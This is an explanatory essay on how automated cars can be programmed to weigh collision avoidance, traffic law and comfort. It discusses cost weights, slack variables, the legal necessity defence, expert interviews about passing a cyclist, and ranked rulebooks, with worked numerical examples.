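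A designer might try to keep everything in one formula by penalizing a collision a million times more than a change of steering, but Gerdes and Thornton warn that such extreme ratios can make the computation unstable. Suppose one degree of steering adds 1 point to the total and each metre of overlap with an obstacle adds 1,000,000. Moving the path by a centimetre can then change the total by 10,000 points, far more than the steering term could add. A sensor's estimate of the obstacle's position may easily shift by a few centimetres between readings, and the steering commands can jump in response.

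The large number also obscures the designer's priorities. An inspector who finds a weight of 1,000,000 on a collision and 1 on each degree of steering can't tell whether the designer meant that collisions are never acceptable, or that one would be acceptable to avoid a million degrees of steering. A constraint makes clear that the car must avoid the collision, however abruptly it has to steer.

Goodall's *Machine Ethics and Automated Vehicles* (2020), first published in 2014, also concludes that cars will probably need more than one ethical theory. Rules alone can fail when programmers reduce human values to code. A car programmed never to harm a person might not brake before a crash, because braking would give its passengers whiplash. Goodall points to radiation protection, which sets a fixed limit on each person's dose and also requires practitioners to justify and optimise the exposure.

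The mathematics doesn't match the philosophy exactly, especially for traffic law. A penalty for crossing the line applies even on an empty road where crossing harms nobody, so it doesn't measure moral consequences. Gerdes and Thornton defend treating traffic laws as costs by observing that drivers balance a quicker trip against the chance and price of a ticket. But a ticket is a consequence for the driver rather than for the people coming the other way, whom the line is there to protect.

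### Getting stuck, and having no plan at all

In their simulations, Gerdes and Thornton first made both edges of the lane hard constraints. The car braked and stayed behind the obstacle. It broke no rule, but it couldn't continue, and it and the obstacle together formed a larger obstacle for everyone behind.

This car is stuck, but its planning problem still has a solution, which is to stop. Suppose instead that a lorry drops its load ten metres in front of a car travelling at 50 km/h, too close for the car to stop. If the car stays in its lane, it hits the load, and if it swerves left, it crosses the line. If hard constraints forbid both and there is no usable shoulder, the planning problem has no solution. Every further constraint makes such situations more likely, and the car must still do something in them.

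The usual remedy is a slack variable, which turns a hard constraint into a soft one. Let y(i) be the position of the car's left side at moment i, and L the position of the line. The hard constraint y(i) ≤ L becomes y(i) ≤ L + s(i), where the slack s(i) is zero or more and measures how many metres the car is over the line. The designer then adds W Σ s(i) to the objective that the planner minimizes, so each metre over the line adds W points. Collision constraints also need slack variables, because sometimes no path avoids a collision, but their weights are much larger.

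Gerdes and Thornton describe the result as a hybrid in which the car follows its duties until they conflict, and the weights then determine which one it violates. This description holds only if the weights are high enough. The solver can use the slack even when the car could satisfy every constraint by stopping, so the car will cross the line whenever crossing carries a lower total penalty than staying in its lane.

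To apply this to the van, J needs a term for waiting. Without one, a car that waits in the middle of its lane has no path error and no steering movement, so its J is 0 and no path can score lower. Suppose each second of expected waiting adds 1 point. The car takes the gentle path, for which J is 31 on either side, and starts with a metre to spare on each side. It then goes over the edge of the lane by 0, 1, 2, 1 and 0 metres, a total of 4. The penalty per metre is 5 for a line that permits passing, 50 for a double yellow line and 15 for the shoulder. All these weights are illustrative.

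| Situation | Wait | Cross the line | Use the shoulder | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Passing zone, 2-minute wait | 120 | 31 + 20 = 51 | 31 + 60 = 91 | Cross |
| Double yellow line, 2-minute wait | 120 | 31 + 200 = 231 | 91 | Shoulder |
| Double yellow line, cyclist on the shoulder, 2-minute wait | 120 | 231 | Would hit the cyclist | Wait |
| The same, but a 10-minute wait | 600 | 231 | Would hit the cyclist | Cross |

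The first two rows follow the pattern of the simulations. In a passing zone, with a low weight on the lane divider, Gerdes and Thornton's car passed on the left. When the oncoming lane was too hazardous, the car could use the shoulder, either without stopping, to keep traffic moving, or only after it had stopped and found no other way forward.

In the last row, the car crosses the double yellow line because the wait is long. Many drivers would do the same on a straight, empty road. But the cost of crossing would also be 231 on a blind bend. A constraint against hitting oncoming vehicles would not stop the car from crossing there, because it covers only vehicles the car has detected. Gerdes and Thornton acknowledge the danger and say that it may be wrong to lower the penalty where the view is poor, however strong the desire to keep moving. With a higher penalty, the car would still cross if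 the wait were long enough. A hard requirement to see enough clear road before crossing would address the danger directly.

In the doctoral thesis *Autonomous vehicle motion planning with ethical considerations*, Thornton (2018) tested this scene with a real automated car on an obstructed two-lane road with a double yellow line. The experiments compared ways of balancing path tracking, obstacle avoidance and traffic law in the steering controller. They show how these choices change the car's behaviour, but driving tests alone can't determine which behaviour is right.

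Slack variables, which let a controller violate a constraint at a penalty, have no moral content of their own. Lee (2023), in *Lane-Keeping Control of Autonomous Vehicles Through a Soft-Constrained Iterative LQR*, added them to a lane-keeping controller to smooth its steering, because jittery commands can make a car unstable. Other engineers prefer to make the line a hard constraint. The survey *Integrating Legal and Logical Specifications in Perception, Prediction, and Planning* describes a planner that looks up the traffic rules for the current scene and removes any manoeuvre that would break them. In a no-passing zone, it disables overtaking rather than penalising it.

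### What the law already allows

In 2016, Gerdes and Thornton suggested treating collision avoidance as a duty and the rules of the road as costs. Their main evidence was that people roll through stop signs, exceed speed limits by a few miles per hour and cross double yellow lines to pass double-parked cars. D'Amato, Dancel and colleagues reject that suggestion in *Exceptional Driving Principles for Autonomous Vehicles* (2022). Gerdes co-wrote the paper with collaborators at Ford, which has a policy of always following the law. They argue that people who treat the traffic code as one consideration among many overlook the rest of the legal system, which already defines when a driver may depart from the code.

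One such provision is the necessity defence. Under Florida's jury instructions, it applies only if the driver faced a real and imminent danger of significant harm, did not intentionally cause that danger, and had no reasonable alternative. The harm avoided must also outweigh the harm done. D'Amato and colleagues cite a California case about reckless driving on the way to a hospital, in which the judge wrote that nobody need "bleed to death at the altar of the Vehicle Code".

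Their own rule for automated cars is narrower. A car may set aside a provision of the traffic code only if all these conditions hold:

- Breaking the provision is necessary to avoid or lessen an imminent collision.
- No lawful manoeuvre would avoid the collision.
- The car predicts that obeying the code would lead to greater harm.
- The manoeuvre does not breach the duty of care that the car owes to any other road user.

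The rule covers only collisions, so a car that followed it would take the lawful route to the hospital even with a dying passenger. The planner must also predict that, by the end of the manoeuvre, the car will be back within the law or in a minimal-risk condition, meaning stopped or otherwise safe. It typically plans only about ten seconds ahead, so without this requirement the car might start to pass an obstacle too long to get round.

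Crossing the line to avoid the lorry's load meets the conditions if the oncoming lane is clear, but crossing to pass the parked van does not, because the car can stop and nobody is in danger. D'Amato and colleagues would allow the car to pass the van by interpreting the traffic code. Where the code lets drivers enter the oncoming lane only to avoid a hazard or obstruction, they let the software count a double-parked vehicle as an obstruction and pass it when that is reasonably safe. A Texas court reasoned similarly about a rule that drivers must stay in their lane as nearly as practical, holding that a driver commits no offence by prudently leaving the lane to avoid a fallen branch or a cyclist who has strayed from a bike lane.

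Crossing the line may be lawful in both cases, but for different reasons. A driver who crosses because of the load breaks the rule but has an excuse, while the rule includes an exception that covers passing the van. The difference matters to the company because a defendant who claims necessity must admit the act and then persuade a judge or jury to excuse it, which a driver who uses a written exception doesn't need to do.

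Gerdes put the position more simply in an interview for Stanford HAI's *Designing Ethical Self-Driving Cars* (2023). He said that a car that crosses a double yellow line to avoid hitting a bicycle, when no traffic is coming, may have violated the traffic code but has not broken the law. This is a little too confident, because a court would decide whether the crossing was necessary, and states define necessity differently. Still, the main point of both the interview and the paper is that a car may cross the line to avoid a collision but may not speed just because the cars around it are speeding.

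### The case for driving like everyone else

Some people in the industry favour what Gerdes calls naturalistic driving, in which an automated car drives as humans do and speeds when they speed. Gerdes objects that this has no legal basis, but the best arguments for it are in his 2016 chapter with Thornton. Google's early self-driving cars had trouble at four-way stops because they waited for other cars to stop completely. A self-driving car that keeps to the limit in the left lane of a freeway annoys the drivers behind it as much as a human driver would. If automated cars slow traffic down, the public may reject them. Gerdes and Thornton also report that Google programmed its cars to exceed the posted limit where doing so made driving safer.

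The safety argument is stronger than the one about annoyance. A car that travels much more slowly than its neighbours makes them brake and change lanes, both of which carry some risk. But speeding is seldom the only way to reduce that risk. A slow car on a freeway can usually move to the right-hand lane, so the argument is stronger on a single-lane road, where it can't. Neither the chapter nor the interview gives accident figures, so it is unclear how much less safe a law-abiding car would be.

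D'Amato and colleagues concede that strict obedience may make journeys slower, but they say it gives lawmakers cars that respond when the law changes. Suppose a town lowers the limit outside a school from 30 to 20 mph. Cars that obey the law slow down as soon as their maps or cameras register the new limit, and they hold back the traffic behind them. Naturalistic cars slow down only when human drivers do. If a company thinks a rule hinders traffic without making anyone safer, D'Amato and colleagues want it to raise the matter with regulators rather than let programmers privately decide which laws to follow.

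This answer depends on regulators responding. A bad rule can stay in force for years, and until it changes, the car has to wait behind the obstacle. The delay may be tolerable for a double yellow line, since an existing exception covers many blocked lanes, but speed limits rarely have an exception for keeping up with traffic.

### Eighteen experts consider a cyclist

A slow cyclist is a harder obstacle than a parked van, because the cyclist is a road user with a right to the lane, and the car can keep moving by staying behind. Suryana, Calvert and colleagues (2025), in *Reasons and Principles for Automated Vehicle Decisions in Ethically Ambiguous Everyday Scenarios*, presented this situation to 18 specialists in automated driving, twelve from academia and six from industry. Seven were based in the Netherlands, six in the United States, four in Britain and one in Israel. As mentioned in connection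 with the hospital trip, they generally tolerated rule-breaking that benefits all road users.

The researchers, from Delft University of Technology, planned each interview for 45 to 60 minutes. They began with open questions about what an automated vehicle should consider when it plans a manoeuvre. They then showed a short video in which a car taking a passenger to an important meeting comes up behind a cyclist travelling at half its speed. The road has solid double yellow lines. The opposite lane is empty at that moment, but no safe passing zone is in sight. The experts said what they thought the road users would do next and why.

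The researchers drew thirteen categories of reasons from the answers to the open questions. These include safety, legal compliance, fairness, efficiency, comfort, local driving customs, the environment and whether the public would accept the car's behaviour. Some concern the car's technical operation, such as how it hands control back to a driver. They also sorted the reasons by level, from broad moral norms through trip planning and manoeuvres down to steering and braking.

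The experts who predicted that the car would follow the cyclist mostly cited the law and safety. Those who predicted that it would overtake gave a wider range of reasons. Five of them expected a human to take the wheel and pass the cyclist, which isn't possible in a robotaxi with nobody in the driver's seat.

The experts were asked only for predictions, but some also said what the car should do. Only one, the sole specialist in the law of automated vehicles, said that it should stay behind the cyclist. The paper attributes arguments for overtaking to six others, who mentioned traffic flow, emissions, passengers' frustration and the stress that a cyclist feels with a car close behind. Some experts cited safety as a reason to avoid a risky manoeuvre, while others cited it as a reason not to hold up traffic.

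The six-to-one split is weak evidence that overtaking is right. The researchers did not ask all 18 experts at this point what the car should do, and they recruited partly through their own contacts. One of the six advocates strict rule-following elsewhere in the paper. The lawyer who dissented may have known something the others did not, and a panel with more lawyers or more cyclists could have leaned the other way. The law also varies. One British expert pointed out that drivers in the UK may overtake a cyclist travelling below 10 mph, which makes the manoeuvre lawful there.

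Suryana and colleagues condensed the answers into three guidelines:

- The car must always put safety first.
- Where strict obedience would get in the way of legitimate values such as comfort, efficiency or environmental quality, the car should take the practical course, provided that it fully maintains safety.
- Obeying the law remains the default, but carefully limited departures can be justified when a rule conflicts with a more important value.

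The Delft framework and Gerdes's later position differ on the second guideline. D'Amato and colleagues would not let a car break an explicit rule for the sake of comfort or time. The Delft framework would, as long as this made nobody less safe, but that condition is hard to meet in the video. Suppose the cyclist rides at 5 metres per second, the car passes at 10, and it has to gain 25 metres to get from a safe distance behind to a safe distance in front. The pass takes 5 seconds and 50 metres of road. An oncoming car at 15 metres per second covers 75 metres in that time, so the passing car needs a clear view of at least 125 metres, plus a margin. Road authorities often paint double lines where drivers can't see that far.

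The Delft group also tested the idea in simulation. *A Framework for Ethical Decision-Making in Automated Vehicles through Human Reasons-based Supervision* (Suryana, Rahmani and colleagues, 2025) gives the driver, the cyclist and the road policymaker each a score from 0 to 1 for how well the car respects their reasons. The driver's score stays at 1 for the first ten seconds of close following and then falls as e^(−0.2(t − 10)), where t is the time in seconds. When any score drops below 0.7, the car looks for a new path, and the planner can temporarily lower the penalty for breaking traffic rules.

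Without this supervision, the car stayed behind the cyclist and reached its goal in 35 seconds. With it, the driver's score fell below 0.7 at 11.5 seconds. The car then crossed into the other lane, passed the cyclist and arrived after 18 seconds. All three scores then returned to 1.

The same threshold applies to every party, but the scoring formulas are not even-handed. The policymaker's score falls as e^(−0.2d), where d is the distance over the centre line in metres. A car in the middle of a 3.5-metre oncoming lane is 1.75 metres over, which gives a score of about 0.70, just above the threshold. A driver's impatience can therefore trigger a new plan less than two seconds after the first ten, while driving on the wrong side of the road might never trigger one. The simulation involved only one car and one cyclist. Suryana and colleagues acknowledge that a threshold can't capture how drivers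 judge oncoming traffic or visibility in hilly country, and they leave open how the planner should choose when the three parties' reasons conflict.

### Everyday choices and unavoidable crashes

Both Delft papers argue that research on the ethics of automated cars has concentrated too much on trolley problems, in which a vehicle must crash and can only choose its victims. Suryana and colleagues think everyday cases deserve more attention because cars encounter them far more often. The interviews support part of this claim by showing that a routine overtaking manoeuvre involves real conflicts between safety, law and convenience, which specialists resolve differently. They can't show that such conflicts matter more than crash dilemmas, because the experts saw only the everyday case and nobody asked them to compare the two.

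Frequency is a better argument for paying attention to everyday driving rules. A fleet that crossed a centre line 50,000 times a day to pass obstacles, with a one-in-ten-million chance of a head-on crash each time, would have such a crash about every 200 days. A small improvement in the rule for crossing could prevent more deaths than a perfect answer to a dilemma that the fleet meets once in ten years. Everyday rules also govern burdens that never appear in crash statistics, such as how long a cyclist has to ride with a car close behind.

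Planners still need a way to handle rare cases. In *Ethical Decision Making During Automated Vehicle Crashes* (2020, first published in 2014), Goodall argues that automated vehicles will almost certainly crash, even when every sensor and algorithm works perfectly, and that some of their decisions beforehand will have a moral component. Gerdes says in the Stanford HAI interview that a car will do something when a collision is unavoidable, whether someone designed that behaviour or it emerged from other rules. This applies even to manufacturers who say they don't program trolley problems.

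One kind of case can also lead to the other within seconds. A car that pulls out to pass a cyclist because the oncoming lane looks empty may meet another car coming over a rise. If it is already alongside the cyclist, its only options may be a head-on crash or steering into the bicycle. A car that had waited for 125 metres of clear road, plus a margin, would be much less likely to end up in that position.

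## A pedestrian steps into the road and the rules conflict

Suppose a pedestrian steps off the kerb just in front of a self-driving car. The car can avoid the pedestrian only by swerving over the centre line, where it may meet an oncoming vehicle. Iowa State University's *For autonomous robots, not all rules are equal* uses this example to introduce the work of Tichakorn Wongpiromsarn, Konstantin Slutsky and Emilio Frazzoli, who want robots to rank their rules instead of weighing them against each other.

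Wongpiromsarn, a computer scientist, objects to one of the usual methods, which adds up safety, legality, efficiency and comfort in a single cost function. A larger weight on safety makes the car more cautious, but the car can still give up some safety for enough of something else. Because only the total counts, engineers also find it hard to see why the car chose as it did.

The other complaint is that dividing constraints into hard and soft can leave the car without guidance. If the car must hit either the pedestrian or the oncoming vehicle, no plan satisfies a hard constraint against collisions, as with the lorry's fallen load. Slack variables would produce an answer, but they require weights, so the first complaint applies again.

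Wongpiromsarn says safety "should be a hard limit that the system never crosses", but her own framework contains no such limits. It assumes that a car may have to break any rule, including the most important one, and selects the least bad violation.

### How a rulebook compares trajectories

Censi, Slutsky and colleagues introduced this framework in *Liability, Ethics, and Culture-Aware Behavior Specification using Rulebooks* (2019) and used it on nuTonomy's self-driving cars. A rulebook compares trajectories, each of which describes the path and timing of the car and everyone else in the scene.

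A rule r gives each trajectory x a number r(x), which is zero if x obeys the rule and grows with the severity of the violation. The choice of measure matters because the car may have to break the rule. If a speed-limit rule scores 1 for any speeding at all, a car that has to speed doesn't improve its score by slowing down again soon. Censi and colleagues suggest counting the time spent above the limit, multiplied if necessary by how far the speed exceeds it. For an unavoidable collision with a person, they suggest measuring the kinetic energy transferred to human bodies, so that the car brakes as hard as it can even if it cannot stop.

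A rulebook consists of a finite set of rules and an ordering of them. Wongpiromsarn (2026), in *Risk-Aware Rulebooks for Multi-Objective Trajectory Evaluation under Uncertainty*, gives an example of each relation that two rules can have:

- One rule ranks above the other, as avoiding collisions ranks above using the turn signals correctly.
- The rules tie, like staying on the drivable part of the road and respecting the direction of the lane.
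- The rules are incomparable, like the safety of property and the safety of animals.

Tied rules rank the same against every other rule, and a designer may merge them into one weighted sum. If two rules are incomparable, nobody has yet specified which matters more, and the designer may leave their order unspecified.

Trajectory x is at least as good as trajectory y if, for every rule r that x violates more than y does (r(x) > r(y)), x violates some higher-ranked rule r′ less than y does (r′(x) < r′(y)). If y is not also at least as good as x, then x is strictly better. Censi and colleagues proved that these preferences never form a cycle, with a better than b, b better than c and c better than a. When the rules are ranked in a single line without ties, the comparison is the lexicographic order that Tummala and Inclezan's planner used for time and penalty points.

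In this illustrative example, the car is travelling at 14 metres per second (about 50 km/h) and the pedestrian is 15 metres ahead when the brakes take hold. If the car brakes at 6 m/s² without swerving, it would hit the pedestrian at √(14² − 2 × 6 × 15) = 4 metres per second. It could also brake while swerving over the centre line or steering into a fence on the near side.

| Trajectory | Harm to people (squared impact speed) | Damage to property | Metres over the line | Discomfort |
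|---|---|---|---|---|
| Brake in lane | 16 | 0 | 0 | 3 |
| Brake and cross the line | 0 | 0 | 1.5 | 4 |
| Brake and hit the fence | 0 | 2 | 0 | 5 |

Harm to people ranks highest, discomfort ranks lowest, and the two rules in between are incomparable. Crossing the line is strictly better than braking in lane. It does worse on line-crossing and discomfort but better on harm, which ranks above both. Hitting the fence is better than braking in lane for the same reason.

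Both swerves are acceptable under the rulebook. They both score zero on harm, the only rule ranked above the line and property rules. Crossing the line does worse on the line rule and hitting the fence does worse on the property rule, but the rulebook does not rank either of these rules above the other. If a manufacturer ranks property above the line, the car will cross the line, and with the reverse ranking it will hit the fence.

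If crossing the line would cause a collision with an oncoming vehicle at 20 metres per second, that option scores 400 on harm and is ruled out. The fence is then the only acceptable choice. If a parked lorry also blocks the way to the fence, the car brakes in lane and hits the pedestrian at 4 metres per second.

Squared impact speed is a crude measure, though. Scraping the oncoming car at 5 metres per second would score 25, so the rulebook would rank hitting the pedestrian, which scores 16, as the better option, even though seat belts and a steel body protect the people in the other car. The kinetic energy transferred to human bodies would be a better measure, but the car would have to predict it in a fraction of a second.

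### Where a weighted sum chooses differently

Suppose an engineer scores the same three trajectories with a single formula that adds 1 for each point of harm, 10 for each point of damage, 20 for each metre over the line and 1 for each point of discomfort. Braking in lane scores 19, hitting the fence 25 and crossing the line 34. The car chooses the lowest score, so it brakes in lane and hits the pedestrian, even though the oncoming lane is empty.

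Raising the weight on harm from 1 to 10 prevents this collision but not every similar one. Braking in lane then totals 163, so the car steers into the fence. If the pedestrian had been 16.25 metres ahead instead of 15, however, the car would have slowed to 1 metre per second by the time it reached them, for a harm score of 1. Braking in lane would total 13, against 25 for the fence, and the car would again hit the pedestrian. A still larger weight would only lower the impact speed at which the car makes this choice.

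Large enough weights can reproduce a ranking of rules if the scores come in steps. If the smallest possible difference in harm is 1 point and all the lower rules together add at most 100 points, any weight above 100 on harm preserves the ranking. Impact speed varies continuously, so differences in harm can be arbitrarily small and no finite weight works for all of them.

Some people would prefer the weighted sum's answer at 1 metre per second, though they could hardly defend it at 4 metres per second. An impact at walking pace can knock an old person down, but it will leave most adults unhurt, while a car that steers off the road may injure somebody its sensors have missed.

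### From 2019 to 2026

The nuTonomy team tested its rulebooks on a research car, a Renault Zoe, under left-hand traffic rules. In one experiment, the researchers simulated two vehicles suddenly appearing about 12 metres ahead, one in each lane, both approaching at 1 metre per second. At 9.5 metres per second, with braking limited to 3.5 m/s², the car needed almost 13 metres to stop, so it could not avoid hitting one of them.

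When a single rule scored the speed at impact, the car swerved into the opposite lane because the longer path gave it more room to slow down. The researchers then split the rule in two and ranked avoiding collisions that would be the car's fault above avoiding collisions caused by others. The car then stayed in its lane and hit the vehicle driving against traffic, at a higher speed than before.

The second result shows how much the outcome depends on which rule ranks highest. A driver may not be at fault for hitting a pedestrian who steps out without warning, but usually is at fault for hitting a car in that car's own lane. If avoiding fault ranked above avoiding harm, the car in the earlier example would hit the pedestrian rather than brush an oncoming vehicle. Censi and colleagues put human safety at the top of their illustrative hierarchy for a robotaxi, which prevents this as long as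 "safety" covers injuries and not just blame.

In another experiment, the car passed a stationary vehicle. When the clearance rule ranked above the lane-keeping rule, the car crossed the lane boundary to leave enough space. When the ranking was reversed, it stayed in its lane and passed closer. nuTonomy's production software had about 15 rules. The team estimated that fully covering the rules in Massachusetts or Singapore would take about 200, including rare ones such as not scaring farm animals, arranged in roughly a dozen ranked groups.

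Several groups then developed the idea. In *Rule-based Optimal Control for Autonomous Driving*, Xiao, Mehdipour and colleagues (2021) added ranked rules for traffic law and reasonable driving to optimal control, the method used in Gerdes and Thornton's car. In *Rules of the Road*, Cai, Phan-Minh and colleagues proposed a protocol that guarantees safety and progress if every vehicle follows it. That guarantee doesn't cover a pedestrian who steps off the kerb, because the pedestrian hasn't agreed to the protocol.

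Wongpiromsarn, Slutsky and Frazzoli combined their work in a paper in *IEEE Transactions on Robotics* in February 2026. Iowa State University reports that their framework can express logical rules, goals such as a short travel time, and constraints, so engineers don't have to choose between these styles of programming. Wongpiromsarn says that their algorithms find plans efficiently and outperform standard methods in situations where those methods fail.

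### A pedestrian who may or may not step out

A rulebook in its original form compares complete outcomes, but a planner has to choose before it knows what the pedestrian will do. In March 2026, Wongpiromsarn extended rulebooks to this case by giving each rule a risk measure and a threshold. The risk measure, ρ, turns the range of possible violations into one number. The threshold, γ, says how much risk is acceptable. A trajectory's score on the rule becomes

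max(ρ − γ, 0)

so every trajectory at or below the threshold scores zero, and the lower rules decide between them.

In her worked example, a car is travelling at 15 metres per second towards a group of pedestrians on the pavement 25 metres ahead. There is a 0.1% chance that somebody will enter the road whatever the car does. There is a further 0.9% chance that somebody will cross if the car slows at all, taking this as a sign that it is giving way, and a further 1% chance that somebody will cross only if it brakes harder than 3 m/s². Harm is again the squared speed at impact. Harm ranks first and lane-keeping second, followed by traffic flow and comfort, which are not ranked against each other.

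| Trajectory | Chance of hitting someone | Harm if it does | Average harm | Other violations |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hold speed | 0.1% | 225 | 0.225 | None |
| Slow gently, at 1 m/s² | 1% | 175 | 1.75 | Traffic flow 1.77 |
| Brake to a stop, at 4.5 m/s² | 0 | 0 | 0 | Traffic flow 15, comfort 12.25 |
| Hold speed, move over 1 metre | 0 | 0 | 0 | Lane-keeping 1 |

Slowing gently causes almost eight times as much harm on average as holding speed, because it leads people to cross in front of a car that will not stop in time. In the worst case, though, slowing causes less harm, 175 against 225. Conditional value at risk, which averages harm over the worst outcomes, can rank either action as safer, depending on the share of outcomes included. Over the worst 1%, it is 22.5 for holding speed and 175 for slowing. Over the worst 0.1%, it is 225 for holding speed and 175 for slowing.

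Each of the four trajectories is best under some setting. If the designer accepts a 0.1% chance of a collision, the car holds its speed. If the designer accepts only a lower chance, the car moves over when a 1-metre departure from the lane is acceptable and brakes to a stop when it isn't. With the worst-case measure, a harm threshold of 200 and no tolerance for leaving the lane, the car slows gently. Wongpiromsarn concludes that no trajectory is best in general, and cites evidence that people also disagree about the best way to drive.

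The probabilities in this example are invented, but a real car's would also be guesses. The 0.1% chance of a collision is exactly at the limit. If the prediction software put it at 0.11%, the car would brake hard or change its path instead of holding its speed. No prediction of a stranger's next step is that precise, so two cars with the same rulebook and slightly different software could respond very differently to the same group of pedestrians.

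The example also has no rule about oncoming traffic. Wongpiromsarn based it on an incident in Romania, where a Tesla steered into the other lane to avoid someone who had fallen onto the road, then collided with an oncoming car. In the table, moving into the other lane scores zero for harm because only hitting pedestrians counts as harm. The rulebook would need another rule and another set of probabilities to account for the collision that happened in Romania.

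In *Risk-Aware Optimal Control with Rulebooks*, Wongpiromsarn (2026) gives an algorithm for finding a good plan when the planner can only estimate each plan's risk by simulation. The algorithm divides the range of possible plans into boxes and evaluates the plan at the centre of each one. It assumes a known limit on how fast risk can change from one plan to the next. If the plan at the centre of a box has a risk of 5, and no other plan in the box can differ from it by more than 2, every plan in the box has a risk between 3 and 7. The algorithm can discard that box if it has already found a plan with a risk of 2, provided the threshold is no higher than 2. It then splits the remaining boxes and repeats, and whenever it stops, it reports how far its plan could be from the best one. She tested it on a mathematical problem with a known answer and on a simulated motorway merge. The reported gap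 measures only the quality of the search, so if the simulation underestimates the chance that a child will run out, the algorithm can certify a dangerous plan as nearly optimal.

Better driving beforehand can sometimes prevent the conflict. *Contingency Planning for Safety-Critical Autonomous Vehicles* (Zheng, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) reviews planners that prepare for several possible futures, much as a human driver prepares to brake at a crossing hidden by a parked van. Such a car follows a path from which it can still stop if somebody appears. In the example with the fence, a car travelling at 13.4 metres per second instead of 14, about 2 km/h slower, would have stopped just short of the pedestrian.

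### A tiny gain on the top rule

Suppose both possible swerves would hit the pedestrian, one at 4 metres per second and the other at 3.99, and the second would also destroy a shopfront. A car that strictly ranks harm to people above any amount of property damage would choose the second, even though the difference in speed is too small to matter to the pedestrian and probably too small for the car to predict.

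*Approximate Multi-Objective Search Under Rulebooks* (Muhammetkulyyev, Salzman and Wongpiromsarn, 2026) gives an abstract example with two plans, where lower scores are better. The first plan scores 1 on the top rule and 1,000,000 on the second rule, while the other plan scores 1.001 and 1. A strict ranking of the rules prefers the first plan, although almost anyone would choose the other.

They loosen the comparison with a tolerance ε. Plan x counts as at least as good as plan y if, for every rule on which x scores more than (1 + ε) times as much as y, there is a higher rule on which x scores less than (1 + ε) times as much. With a tolerance of 10%, each of the two plans is at least as good as the other, so the search treats them as equivalent. The tiny gain no longer decides the choice, but the enormous loss doesn't affect it either, and the search may return either plan.

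A stricter definition would give the intuitive answer. Under it, an improvement on a higher rule excuses a loss on a lower one only if the improvement exceeds the tolerance. Muhammetkulyyev and colleagues rejected it because the search needs comparisons that it can chain together. For example, suppose three plans score (3, 4, 2), (2, 2, 2) and (4, 1, 1), where lower is better, the first rule ranks above the other two, and the tolerance is 100%. The plan (3, 4, 2) is approximately as good as (2, 2, 2), since none of its scores is more than double. The plan (2, 2, 2) beats (4, 1, 1) outright on the top rule. But under the stricter definition (3, 4, 2) is not approximately as good as (4, 1, 1), because its score on the second rule is more than double, and only a top score below 2 would excuse that. A search could therefore discard (4, 1, 1) because (2, 2, 2) beat it, then keep (3, 4, 2) to represent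 (2, 2, 2), and be left with no acceptable plan to represent (4, 1, 1).

A percentage tolerance also does nothing when the better score is zero, since 110% of zero is still zero, so even slight harm still counts decisively against a plan when the alternative causes none. That result is probably what most people want when the choice is between hitting a pedestrian and missing one, but it is a problem for rules that a car can break by a centimetre.

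The thresholds in risk-aware rulebooks deal with part of the problem. Wongpiromsarn introduced them to prevent "over-optimization of higher-priority rules", and they work as long as the car can get below the threshold. In the shopfront case both impacts are far above any reasonable limit, so the comparison is as strict as before. Thresholds also require somebody to specify how much risk to a pedestrian is acceptable, which ranking was supposed to make unnecessary. But an inspector can read a limit of 0.1% and object to it, whereas the risk allowed by a weighted sum depends on every other weight in the formula.

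### Ranking rules ten times a second

Finding all the acceptable plans takes a lot of computation because their number can grow exponentially with the size of the map. Muhammetkulyyev and colleagues tested their search on a road map with 321,270 locations and four rules, one ranked above the rest. An earlier exact method failed to solve any of the test problems within five minutes. Their search solved all but the three largest and took less than five seconds on the smaller ones. That is fast enough for choosing a route but too slow for reacting to a pedestrian who has stepped into the road.

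*Real-Time Rulebook-Aware Nonlinear MPC for Autonomous Driving with Priority-Biased Tiered Slacks* (Hajieghrary, Walter and colleagues, 2026) describes a controller that replans every tenth of a second. Its nine families of rules are sorted into four tiers: safety, regulation, comfort and efficiency. Each tier has its own slack variable at each moment of the plan, and the penalty is the square of the slack times a weight. The weight is 100,000,000 for safety, 100,000 for regulation, 100 for comfort and 1 for efficiency.

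The result is again a weighted sum, and they acknowledge that it only biases the car towards the higher tiers. Squaring the violations makes the penalties for small ones very low. A safety violation of 0.001 adds 100 points and a regulatory violation of 0.04 adds 160, so the controller would accept the first to avoid the second. They did not solve the tiers strictly one after another because that would require several difficult optimisations in every cycle.

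They tested the controller in simulation on 150 traffic scenes recorded by Waymo and scored it against 25 rules. On the 16 rules about safety, regulation and interaction with others, it complied 93.6% of the time. A replay of the human driver's recorded path scored 93.7%, and two simpler planners scored 91.8% and 91.5%. The median planning time was 28 milliseconds. Without a time limit, the slowest cycle took 5.74 seconds, long enough for a car at 14 metres per second to travel 80 metres. With a 90-millisecond limit, after which the controller used the best plan it had found so far, the slowest cycle took 104 milliseconds.

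Giving all four tiers the same weight increased the shortfall against the human driver from 0.04 to 0.91 percentage points. Raising all four weights to 100,000,000 made it 1.03 points, so the improvement came from the differences between the weights, not their size. The effect is consistent but small. Despite the small average shortfall, the controller did 2.9 points worse than the human at staying off surfaces that cars can't cross and 2.3 points worse at keeping to the speed limit, mostly in the scenes where its path differed most from the recorded one.

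These tests provide little evidence about how the controller would handle a pedestrian stepping off the kerb. The controller received everyone's exact position from the simulator and predicted that people would keep moving in a straight line at a constant speed, which a person who steps off the kerb does not do. Twelve of the 25 rules, including the one about yielding at crossings, had no term of their own in the controller. The controller still yielded slightly more often than the human driver, but Hajieghrary and colleagues attribute such results to the effect of other rules or to the rule rarely applying.

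### Who sets the order

Someone has to rank harm above property and decide whether fault ranks above harm. Censi and colleagues want nationwide or global regulations, drawn up after an informed public debate, to set the priorities that concern safety and liability, rather than leaving them to engineers. They would let each manufacturer set the rest. Most of the discussion so far has been among specialists, for example at a full-day workshop on behavioural rulebooks held in 2026 at IEEE IV, a conference on intelligent vehicles.

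Slutsky gives Iowa State University an example of how the law and companies could divide the job of ranking rules. A law might put avoiding harm to humans or property first and leave open whether staying in lane matters more than keeping away from the kerb. Each company could then rank those two as it liked, as long as both stayed below the rule about harm.

Censi and colleagues support this arrangement with a proof that three changes to a rulebook never reverse a strict preference it already contains. A company may rank two rules that the law left incomparable, merge tied rules into one (for example by a weighted sum), or add a new rule below all the others. Wongpiromsarn adds that rankings of this kind can always be completed into a single order, and that a plan that is best under that order is also among the best under the original law. After a crash, a court could therefore check whether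 the public rulebook allowed the car's choice, without having to know how the company had settled the remaining details.

A fixed order still leaves companies a lot of power. In the example with the pedestrians on the pavement, two manufacturers could both rank harm first, as the law required, yet one could build a car that held its speed and the other a car that braked to a stop. The cars would differ only in their risk measures and thresholds. To prevent this, the law would have to specify how to measure harm and how much risk to accept, and regulators would need to check each company's predictions as well as its rulebook.

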